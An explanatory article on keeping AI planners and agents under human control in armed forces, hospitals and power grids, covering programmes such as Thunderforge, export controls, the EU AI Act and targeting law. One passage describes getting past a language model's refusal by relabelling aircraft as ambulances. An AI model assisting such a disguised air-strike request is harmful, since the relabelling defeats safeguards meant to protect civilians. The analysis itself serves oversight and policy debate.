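# Keeping AI planning systems under human control in armed forces, hospitals and critical infrastructure

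## Planning systems, AI agents and the places they work

A planning system, or planner, is software that works out which actions to take, and in what order, to get from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have built planners since the 1960s, in a branch of artificial intelligence called automated planning. In the last few years developers have also begun to put planning into AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by planning and by using software tools or equipment. Most agents today are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text.

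Armed forces, hospitals and the operators of power and water networks are adopting planning systems and AI agents for work in which a bad plan can kill people. Human control here means people's ability to understand, direct, refuse and stop what such a system does. This control depends partly on how the system arrives at a plan and partly on who has to act before the plan takes effect. A good deal of confusion about "keeping a human in the loop" comes from failing to separate these two factors.

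### The parts of a plan

Suppose a patient in an emergency department needs a bed on a ward. A *state* is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment. Here, the patient is in the emergency department, and bed 12 is empty and dirty. An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. Cleaning bed 12 requires that the bed is empty and dirty, and its effect is that the bed is clean. Moving the patient requires that the patient is in the emergency department and that the bed is empty and clean. Its effects are that the patient is in bed 12 and the bed is no longer empty. The *goal* is the set of facts wanted at the end, here just that the patient is in bed 12. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, in this case cleaning the bed and then moving the patient. The reverse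 order is not a plan, because the bed must be clean before the patient can be moved.

Let a state *s* be a set of facts. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set of facts it deletes, del(*a*). The action is possible in *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the new state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A sequence of actions is a plan for goal *G* if each action is possible in the state where it is applied and *G* is a subset of the final state. This is essentially the scheme of STRIPS, a planner from around 1970. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, count it among the forerunners of today's agents.

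A classical planner searches through the states that such a model allows until it reaches one containing the goal. The search can be enormous, since *n* true-or-false facts give up to 2ⁿ states, which is more than a billion for thirty facts. Checking a finished plan takes much less computation, because a small separate program can step through it once and confirm that every precondition holds.

The model may still not match the ward. If the people who wrote it forgot that an infectious patient needs a single room, the planner can put that patient in a shared bay, and the plan will pass every formal check. But an infection-control nurse and an engineer can find the missing precondition by going through the model file before anyone switches the planner on. The planner also cannot propose an action that nobody wrote down. However, somebody has to write all this and keep it current, and a hospital,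 let alone a theatre of war, has far more relevant facts than anyone will ever list.

### Agents built on a language model

An agent spares its users most of that writing. A bed manager can type "free up six beds by this evening", and the language model interprets the request, splits it into subtasks, calls a tool to query a database or message the cleaning team, for example, reads the result and revises the plan. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design study for the Brazilian armed forces, describes this as a loop of reasoning, action and observation that repeats until the agent reaches the goal or needs a person to intervene. Rickli and Knappe divide an agent into a perception module that takes in data, a cognitive module that plans and decides, an action module that operates the tools, and a learning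 module that adjusts the agent's behaviour from feedback.

Autonomy is the power to act independently, while agency is the degree to which a system can adaptably reach goals in a complex environment with little direct supervision. A pump on a timer has autonomy but almost no agency. The systems that worry people in this field have a fair amount of both.

Some things are easier to check with an agent. The request and the agent's notes are in ordinary language, so a ward manager can read them without learning a notation, and a log of tool calls records what the agent did. An agent that observes as it goes may also notice that bed 12 is still dirty, where a fixed plan would fail.

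The goal gets harder to check. "Free up six beds" is compatible with sending home six people who are not ready to go, and the manager may not discover that the model interpreted it that way until the discharge letters appear. The preconditions and effects are even harder to check. The model relies on something like them, but they are in its trained parameters, not in a file that anyone can inspect, and a fluent written explanation is no substitute. Bryce Goodman, who leads the US military's Thunderforge planning project, says in an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. The plan looks thoughtful until someone examines the reasoning and finds no logical coherence in it. A planning officer would catch that error, but might miss a wrong fuel-consumption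 figure on page nine.

Developers can combine the approaches by having the agent call a conventional planner or simulator and report the result. The numbers then come from a model that specialists can inspect, but the agent still chooses what to simulate, which inputs to use, and which results to show people.

### How well current models plan

For years, language models did badly on the problems planning researchers use to test their own planners, but they have improved. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 the formal rules and tasks of several domains from the International Planning Competition and asked for complete plans. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established classical planner run on the same tasks for comparison.

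The researchers then replaced the meaningful names in the rules with arbitrary ones. All three language models did worse, though the drop was smaller than earlier work had found for older models. Renaming makes no real difference to a classical planner, which uses only the structure of the rules, so the drop suggests that the language models relied partly on familiar words. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because real wards and substations have meaningful names but also local codes and odd exceptions that were absent from the models' training data.

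These models date from 2025 and newer ones have followed, which would probably score at least as well. A larger reservation is that the test supplied a complete and correct set of rules for each task, whereas much of the job in a headquarters or a hospital is finding out what the rules are.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a more sweeping objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the fragment of text that it reads or writes. Sikka argues that when a task needs more operations than this limit allows, the model cannot reliably compute the right answer and will make something up. This seems right for a single answer of fixed length. The argument is weaker for agents, which can write out long intermediate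 reasoning and hand the heavy computation to a solver. It still gives a buyer a reason to ask which parts of a plan came from a solver and which from the language model alone.

Task length is probably the more practical worry. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents perform acceptably on short tasks but much worse on long ones, because they make planning errors, lose earlier information and accumulate mistakes. If each step of a plan has a 0.98 probability of being right, independently of the others, a twenty-step plan has about a 67 per cent chance of being entirely right (0.98²⁰), and a fifty-step plan about 36 per cent. Real errors are not independent, and an agent that observes and replans can repair some of them, though only those it notices.

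### Proposing, approving and carrying out

When a plan is carried out, it is useful to ask which steps the system takes and which a person takes. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* contrasts a tool that suggests the best time to visit Italy with an agent that goes on to book the flights and the hotel. There may or may not be an approval step between the suggestion and the booking.

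A decision-support system only proposes options or plans, which a person must adopt before anything happens. In military headquarters, each candidate plan presented to a commander is called a "course of action". Three phrases have become standard for systems that are allowed to do more than propose.

| Term | Who proposes | Who approves | Who carries it out | If no person responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
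| Human in the loop | The system | A person, before each action | A person or the system | Nothing happens |
| Human on the loop | The system | Nobody beforehand; a person watches and can intervene | The system | The action goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | The system | Nobody | The system | The action goes ahead, and no one is in place to stop it |

The terms describe individual actions rather than whole systems. The same agent may query a database with nobody watching, rerun a simulation while an analyst looks on, and wait for a signature before sending an order. In the system Braga and colleagues propose, for example, agents gather and correlate information with some freedom, but a human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems, and the agents do not carry out offensive actions by themselves.

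Suppliers use the phrases more loosely. Scale AI builds Thunderforge, and its paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) contrasts people "in the loop", who approve every action, with commanders "on the loop", who receive higher-level courses of action to decide on. By the definitions in the table, that commander is still in the loop, because no course of action takes effect until the commander picks one. But the paper also foresees systems operating with full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy has disrupted communications, which is out of the loop by any definition. A buyer who hears "on the loop" should therefore ask what the system does if the commander does not respond. Project Ploughshares worries about the opposite case, in which people keep formal final approval but have lost any real part in the decision.

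### A hospital and a control room

Hospital planning typically means fitting patients to scarce beds, theatres and staff. NHS England's Federated Data Platform, which runs on software from the US company Palantir, includes a tool for operating lists. It combines waiting lists, theatre schedules and staff rosters to show booking staff which patients could fill which slots. The tool provides decision support, so staff still make the booking and can ring the patient first.

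Operators in a utility control room have to plan around equipment that is out of service, for example by scheduling power line maintenance for a time when the rest of the network can carry the load. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, would pilot Genie, a generative-AI program from the energy-software company OATI, to analyse outage reports that its engineers had been going through by hand. Analysing reports is much less direct than operating equipment such as circuit breakers, but it does affect which outages the engineers examine closely. The article also raised the possibility that software of this kind would later make some grid decisions autonomously.

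### Thunderforge

Military headquarters produce plans on a different scale. Scale AI estimates that a theatre-level plan takes up to two years to produce under the seven-step US joint planning process, and that even small adjustments take months. The company has an interest in making the existing process sound slow, but few planners would call it fast.

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is trying to speed up military planning with AI agents through a project called Thunderforge. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the project and announced it in March 2025. Scale AI holds the prototype contract, Microsoft supplies language-model technology, and Anduril, a maker of military software and drones, contributes its Lattice platform. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European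 Command, two of the regional headquarters that direct US forces.

What Thunderforge produces is less certain than the announcements suggest. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted software that could digest large volumes of planning information, draft operations plans and orders, and automatically wargame courses of action, comparing their advantages and risks. Those were requirements, and the use on record is narrower. In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025) that the command was using a language model to assess courses of action and was about to bring Thunderforge into Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The IEEE Spectrum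 report describes agents that critique war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed, and it dates a tabletop test to June.

Scale AI describes a three-layer system in which planners type requests in ordinary language, agents translate these into calls to simulation software and summarise the output, and the simulations run on physics-based models that the Pentagon has validated. One of the first of these models, SAFE-SiM from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, can simulate a campaign faster than real time. Specialist analysts normally operate such models, a run can take days, and modelling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. If planners can start runs themselves, more plans will get some quantitative test. But specialists also know when a model does not fit the question, and the interface does not obviously replace that knowledge.

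Agents can also start further runs with altered variables without a planner requesting each one. According to Scale AI, testing was under way at both commands in January 2026, but plans could not yet update themselves from live sensor data. An advertisement for the company's later e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, attributes the time saving in the title to the company's agents.

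### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced a broader effort, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The work builds on Palantir's command-and-control software and on agent-coordination software from a smaller firm, Lumbra. Palantir's software underpins Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that US forces used in the Iran war.

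The release says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken at its word, this means people control strikes. It does not say who decides which developments count as critical or which options never reach the commander. Because the system scans continuously, the agents must be making many of those decisions. Other official descriptions are looser. The project listing on AI.mil gives the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. MeriTalk reports that the department described the network as keeping humans in "supervisory roles", which could mean approving each action or merely watching. The release promises rigorous testing and oversight but does not explain how either will work.

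In practice, whether humans approve agents' actions or only watch them is likely to change task by task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank heads Army Cyber Command, which is building its own workforce of agents to run, defend and attack networks. In October 2026 he said that all of their work still had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). His staff review daily and weekly which tasks the agents may do alone, and they add tasks as the agents perform well. This procedure is sensible for one command watching its own agents closely, but it may not work as the number of agents grows. A Defense Department intelligence security official from outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that people across the department could now build their own agents, that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge,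 and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

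## Why one planner can serve a hospital and a headquarters

Thunderforge and a hospital's tool for filling operating lists have different users, and their mistakes have different consequences, but both can use the same planning method. A problem small enough to solve on paper shows why.

### Three vehicles and three sites

An ambulance dispatcher has three ambulances, A, B and C, and one patient waiting at each of three sites. Each ambulance must go to a different patient. The travel times in minutes are:

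| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 8 |

All three ambulances are closest to site 1, so the dispatcher cannot just send each one to its nearest patient. There are six possible assignments.

| A goes to | B goes to | C goes to | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 + 3 + 8 = 16 |
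| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 + 7 + 6 = 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 + 3 + 9 = 21 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 + 8 + 6 = 23 |

The best total is 16 minutes, with A going to site 2, B to site 1 and C to site 3. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the time vehicle *i* needs to reach site *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if vehicle *i* goes to site *j* and 0 otherwise. The planner minimises the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ over all vehicles and sites, with exactly one site for each vehicle and one vehicle for each site. Ten vehicles and ten sites allow 3,628,800 assignments, but methods known since the 1950s find the best one without listing them all.

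If we relabel the ambulances as aircraft and the patients as targets, the nine numbers become flight times, and the best answer is still A to 2, B to 1 and C to 3. The computation is unchanged because it doesn't use the words "ambulance" or "patient".

Suppose next that C must not go to site 3. The dispatcher adds one line, *x*_C3 = 0, which rules out two of the six assignments, including the best one. The best remaining assignment sends A to site 2, B to site 3 and C to site 1, for a total of 18 minutes. The reason for the line might be that ambulance C has no ventilator and the patient at site 3 needs one. In the headquarters version, it might be that aircraft C carries a bomb too large to use at site 3, which is next to a school. The line is the same in both cases, and the planner has no access to the reason for it.

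The planner also cannot check whether the limit is the right one. If the dispatcher forgets the line, the planner returns a 16-minute plan and reports it as optimal. If the dispatcher types C2 by mistake, the planner also returns a 16-minute plan and sends C to site 3, with no warning, because the plan satisfies the constraint as entered. The correct limit visibly adds two minutes, but the harm it prevents appears nowhere in the output, so a commander or bed manager under pressure will be tempted to remove the limit.

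Language models complicate this a little, because names affect their answers, as their lower scores on renamed planning problems showed, and because developers train them to refuse some requests. A model might therefore help with the ambulances and refuse to help with the air strike. However, a user can describe the aircraft as ambulances and change the names back in the answer. A filter on words will stop careless users and some malicious ones, but it is a poor substitute for knowing who is using the planner and for what.

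### What differs between the uses

The hospital and military versions of a planner differ in ways that people can inspect, including the data they need. A hospital planner needs bed records, while a targeting planner needs intelligence about the enemy. A hospital can refuse to load that intelligence, and an intelligence agency can refuse to release it.

The list of actions also differs between a hospital and a headquarters. A hospital has no reason to include "strike" in a classical planner's model. An agent's list is harder to read because it is every tool the agent can call and everything those tools can do.

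People also choose the objective, and a small change in it can alter the plan even when the data stay the same. In the example, if the dispatcher wants to minimise the longest wait for any patient, the planner switches from the 16-minute plan, which leaves one patient waiting 8 minutes, to the 18-minute plan, in which nobody waits more than 7. A headquarters might instead maximise the expected damage to an enemy. The choice of objective has no technically correct answer. Rickli and Knappe point out that today's agents still pursue broad goals set by humans, so someone is answerable for the goal even when the agent works out the subtasks.

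Finally, the equipment connected to the planner differs. The example's output, three pairs of labels, may appear on a dispatcher's screen or go straight to the vehicles as an order.

Rules can apply at each of these points, all of which are outside the optimising code. Governments have still put much of their effort into controlling the technology itself, and the history of its transfer between uses helps explain why they worry about it and why it is difficult to control.

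### The record of transfer

As the United States began moving forces to Saudi Arabia in 1990, Ted Kral, a programme manager at the research company BBN Technologies, proposed an AI system to help people plan the movement of equipment and troops from Europe. It became the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. According to Hedberg (2002), Victor Reis, then director of DARPA, said that DART repaid all of the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. Reis was praising his own agency's spending, so his claim deserves some caution, but DART did bring planning research into wartime use.

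In the same war, 60 per cent of the patients whom US Transportation Command airlifted went to a different hospital from the one originally planned, according to Route Fifty's *DOD administers system cure* (1997). The Defense Department responded with a decision-support system for airlift and medical evacuation. It had spent more than $25 million on the system by 1997 and expected the total to reach $40 million by the end of that year. The two programs may not have shared any code, but assigning wounded soldiers to aircraft and beds is much the same kind of problem as assigning tanks to ships and ports.

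A later transfer adapted a game-playing algorithm for the U-2, a US reconnaissance aircraft. The resulting AI system, ARTUµ, flew on 15 December 2020. Fortune (2020) reported that it was based on MuZero, which Google's sister company DeepMind had developed and made publicly available. A post about the flight, quoted by The Washington Times (2020), confirms that the team "modified world-leading μZero gaming algorithms" for the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *AI Copilot*, does not mention MuZero. It reports that Air Force researchers trained ARTUµ in more than half a million simulated runs, and that its main job on the flight was to find enemy missile launchers during a simulated strike. The researchers designed ARTUµ to be easy to transfer to other systems, so the next transfer should take less work.

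In 2017 Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of poker. Poker matters to planners because players must act without seeing their opponents' cards, and opponents bluff. In the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Frank Pfenning, head of the university's computer science department, listed military strategy and medical treatment planning among the fields that could benefit. Sandholm founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt the work for government. That August the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, which now runs Thunderforge, according to an article republished by the think tank CNAS (2019).

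Libratus's successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It first computes a rough "blueprint" strategy by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it searches a few moves ahead in more detail and works out how it would act with every hand it might hold, so that its bets do not reveal its cards. The Army and the National Science Foundation paid for the underlying mathematics, and Facebook paid for the work on poker, according to the U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* (2019). With Army money, Sandholm and his students were also developing treatment plans that steer a patient's immune system against cancer, with the disease taking roughly the opponent's place. Other Army-funded game theory was already helping the US Coast Guard schedule its resources and helping rangers in Uganda protect elephants.

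Facebook's involvement came with an assurance, quoted in Quartz, that Pluribus's "poker-specific code" would "not be applied to defense applications". Quartz also reported that Strategy Robot existed to sell military applications of research from the same laboratory. The two statements are compatible because the assurance covered only the poker code. It did not restrict use of the mathematics for acting against an opponent with hidden information, which was the useful part.

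These cases suggest that a finished civil planner cannot quickly be turned into a weapon. Organisations took a general method from one field to another, then spent money and time on data, simulations and integration. General-purpose agents, which need no hand-written model, will probably reduce that work. Rickli and Knappe call the dual-use (civil and military) potential of agentic AI "inherent". This seems right, although a headquarters still needs its own data and connections before an agent is of much use.

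### Restricting the technology

One way to govern a dual-use planner is to restrict who can obtain it. Forty-two states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps a common list of dual-use goods, software and technology. The list has no legal force until it is adopted into law, as the European Union has done through Regulation 2021/821. The regulation requires a licence to export listed items. It also requires one for some unlisted items intended for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Wassenaar's separate munitions list covers software specially designed for military command and control, which excludes a general solver for assignment problems. Wassenaar and the EU regulation also largely exempt software already in the public domain.

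The United States tried to go further by controlling model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted models less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the control. BIS believed that no model yet met the criteria.

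The control never had much effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026. Meanwhile, US policy on chips moved in both directions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft that would have tied large chip exports to investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

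The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it deletes the control on model weights and regulates access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides remote computing above a threshold to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting the load between them. The rule also requires licences for chips going to several other countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

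WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed. A court may therefore have to decide how much of the rule is valid.

Technology controls are also limited because the methods are public and many planners run on ordinary computers. Export licences cannot withdraw published methods for solving the assignment problem, and MuZero was taken from a public source and used on a spy plane. Defenders can fairly argue that chip controls slow a rival's most capable agents, because the largest models need thousands of scarce chips to train and many to run at scale, and officials can count chips. But chip controls do little about planners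 in general, because a planner that fits on a laptop can still choose the wrong target.

Export controls also distinguish users mainly by nationality. The November rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, but has no similar exemption for hospitals. A data centre's count combines all its Chinese customers, whether they design missiles or schedule nurses. The rule does not limit how a US headquarters uses its own planner.

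The government can also restrict a single model by order. On 12 June 2026 it directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in some cybersecurity tasks. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company disabled both models for every customer in response. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a company statement calling the order a misunderstanding and reports that it arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. A hospital whose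 bed planner called one of those models would have lost access to that model just before the weekend. Anyone who builds a planner on an outside model should know which of their tools call it and how to work without them.

### Restricting the purpose

Lawmakers can also regulate how a technology is used rather than the technology itself. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, takes this approach. Under Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exclusion also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. Regulation 2026/1744 amended Article 2 in 2026, according to the online edition *Article 2*, so anyone relying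 on paragraph 3 should check the current official text.

Recital 24, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, gives the grounds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, they include the special nature of defence policy and its place under public international law. The recital also treats national security as the sole responsibility of the member states, and it explains how the exclusion works when one system has several uses. The text reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX covers the case in which a military system moves temporarily or permanently to civil work. Applied to planners, the recital gives these results:

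| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A supplier sells a planner only to armed forces, for military use | No |
| A supplier sells one planner to both hospitals and armed forces | Yes, and the supplier must comply; the military use itself stays outside |
| An army lends its planner to a civil ambulance service after a flood | Yes, for the civil use; whoever uses it there must ensure compliance |
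| An army takes a hospital planner and uses it to assign aircraft to targets | No, for that military use |

Recitals guide courts in interpreting EU law but do not bind them as articles do. Even so, suppliers can use the table as a guide. A company that wants to sell to both civilian and military customers cannot avoid the Act by pointing to its military sales. If the civilian use is high-risk under the Act, the company must meet the duties that apply to that use. The military customer can then ask for the documents the company produces to meet those duties, although the Act does not require it to ask.

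The last row shows the main difficulty, which is that a planner's purpose can change while its software stays the same. Under Article 2(3), that change can remove the Act's protection just when the planner begins to propose whom to kill. The exclusion does not make that use lawful, since the law of armed conflict and national law still apply, but rules written specifically for AI no longer apply where many people would most want them.

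The boundary is also hard to locate. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, it is difficult in practice and in law to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it does not. If an interior ministry used a planner to position ambulances and armed police before a possible terrorist attack, officials could describe this as national security or public security, and they would have a reason to choose whichever carried fewer duties. The post adds that other laws or a future court ruling might narrow the exception.

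Still, investigators can establish a planner's purpose after the event if the organisation kept records of who set its objective, which data they loaded and what they did with the answer. A court could settle those questions much more easily than it could decide whether an algorithm is civil or military by nature. Suppliers can also write purpose limits into their terms, though a large customer may resist them strongly, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The Pluribus assurance shows why such limits need careful drafting, because a limit on named code leaves the same people free to reuse the method elsewhere.

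### Restricting the connection to equipment

An organisation can also limit what the planner is able to operate. On the U-2, the crew handed the sensor to ARTUµ after take-off. ARTUµ also handled tactical navigation, while the pilot flew the aircraft and shared the radar with it. ARTUµ could therefore search badly and miss a launcher, but it could not put the aircraft into a dive. The human pilot was an extra safeguard. According to Fortune, Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote that the service was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an adversary could too easily trick the AI systems of the time into a wrong decision.

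A restriction of this kind works regardless of who made the planner or what they say it is for. It is also relatively easy to check. An engineer can list the commands a planner is allowed to send, remove one, and test whether the planner can still send it. The ambulance planner, for example, might be allowed to write on the dispatcher's screen but not to message the vehicles.

A planner with no direct connection to equipment can still cause harm, because people can carry out a bad plan by hand. If the dispatcher reads "C to site 3" from the screen and repeats it over the radio, the patient gets an ambulance without a ventilator, just as if the planner had sent the message itself. A targeting planner with no link to a weapon can likewise contribute to a wrongful strike when staff accept its list. Having people carry out the plan does limit the number of actions to what they can physically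 do, and it gives someone a chance to remember the ventilator. How useful that chance is depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree. They may well have both at three assignments an hour, but they probably have neither at three hundred.

Connections can also be indirect, especially with agents. A grid operator might deny an agent any access to circuit breakers but let it edit the outage schedule. If another program issues switching orders from that schedule, the agent can still affect the breakers. The same applies to an agent that can send messages, because staff or other software may act on them. The engineer therefore has to go beyond listing the planner's own permissions and trace each output to its final effect.

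Limits on a planner's connections may also loosen over time. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Fortune that the U-2 flight was an ominous sign of a move towards aircraft that select targets and fire by themselves. One flight with a sensor does not establish this, and Roper's stated caution suggests otherwise. But an organisation that adds one permission after each successful trial can give a system full autonomy without ever deciding to.

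According to WilmerHale, BIS's November chip rule treats switching installed chips from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even though no hardware has moved. A hospital or headquarters could apply the same principle to its planner by requiring fresh approval for a new objective, a new kind of action or a new connection, even when the code has not changed.

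## Finding the rules for military planning

Suppose a staff officer in a regional headquarters has an AI planner that ranks targets and drafts courses of action. It has no connection to any weapon, and the commander decides which of its proposals to carry out. The EU's AI Act excludes military use, so the relevant rules are the law of armed conflict, US policy written mainly for weapons, and Pentagon guidance on AI, which has less force than the other two. The law of armed conflict is the most binding, and most of it applies whether or not anyone classes the planner as a weapon.

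### The duties of people who plan an attack

The main treaty text on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. *Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

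Article 57 of the protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That covers the commander who adopts a plan and, arguably, the staff officer who chose the AI planner's inputs and recommended the result. Software has no legal duties, so a target list from an AI planner has the same standing as one from a junior analyst, and whoever adopts it is responsible for it.

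A commander must do everything feasible to verify each target before attacking it, even when the planner that proposed it has a good record. If 95 per cent of a planner's past proposals were correct and it now proposes fifty targets, two or three are probably wrong, and the commander cannot tell which ones from the percentage. A good record may still justify using the planner to find candidates.

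Proportionality is harder to fit into a planner. One way is to score each strike as *v* − λ*h*, where *v* is the military value that staff have assigned to the target, *h* is the expected number of civilian deaths, and λ is the weight given to those deaths. A target with *v* = 60 and *h* = 5 scores 10 if λ is 10, so it stays on the list, but it scores −15 and is dropped if λ is 15. The law doesn't set a value for λ. It requires people to judge whether the harm from a particular attack would be excessive, and a weight that a contractor entered months earlier isn't a judgment about that attack. The staff officer should find out who set the weight and make sure the commander sees *v* and *h* separately.

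Article 36 of the protocol also requires parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before using it. It is debatable whether this covers AI planners. A planner does not fire weapons, but a headquarters that starts using software to generate its target lists has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own directives require legal reviews of weapons.

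### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers a planner

The best known of those directives is 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it appears not to cover the network-attacking agents Army Cyber Command is building.

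For the meaning of "weapon system" the directive refers to the department's dictionary, where the term covers one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to operate. A planner on a headquarters server probably falls outside that, though "equipment" gives a determined lawyer something to argue with. The answer changes as the planner gets closer to a weapon:

| Arrangement | Position under the directive |
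|---|---|
| The planner sends a target list to a commander's screen and is not part of a weapon system | Probably outside |
| The planner is part of a weapon system and cues or ranks targets; an operator selects each one | Semi-autonomous: testing and legal review apply, but no senior review |
| The planner picks targets for armed drones, which attack without a further human decision | Autonomous: senior review before development and again before fielding |
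| The planner assigns interceptors to incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review if it defends a crewed ship or a staffed base |

The boundary between the second and third rows depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a type of tank is not. A commander who approves "any tank of this type in the valley" has therefore not selected targets, and a drone that then finds and attacks the tanks is autonomous. A commander who clicks through three hundred named targets has selected all of them. The directive sets no minimum time or amount of information for each click.

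The Pentagon has promised that Agent Network will not select or strike targets autonomously, which closely follows the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Software that only filters possible targets for a commander does not meet that definition.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing the gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets. The argument for this is strong when staff adopt nearly all of the software's proposals, because the software then has more influence on who dies than the missile's guidance does. But maps, weather forecasts and personnel databases also feed target lists, and a senior review of each would overwhelm the reviewers. A narrower rule could cover only software whose output specifies a person or place to attack, which would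 include the staff officer's planner but not the weather forecast.

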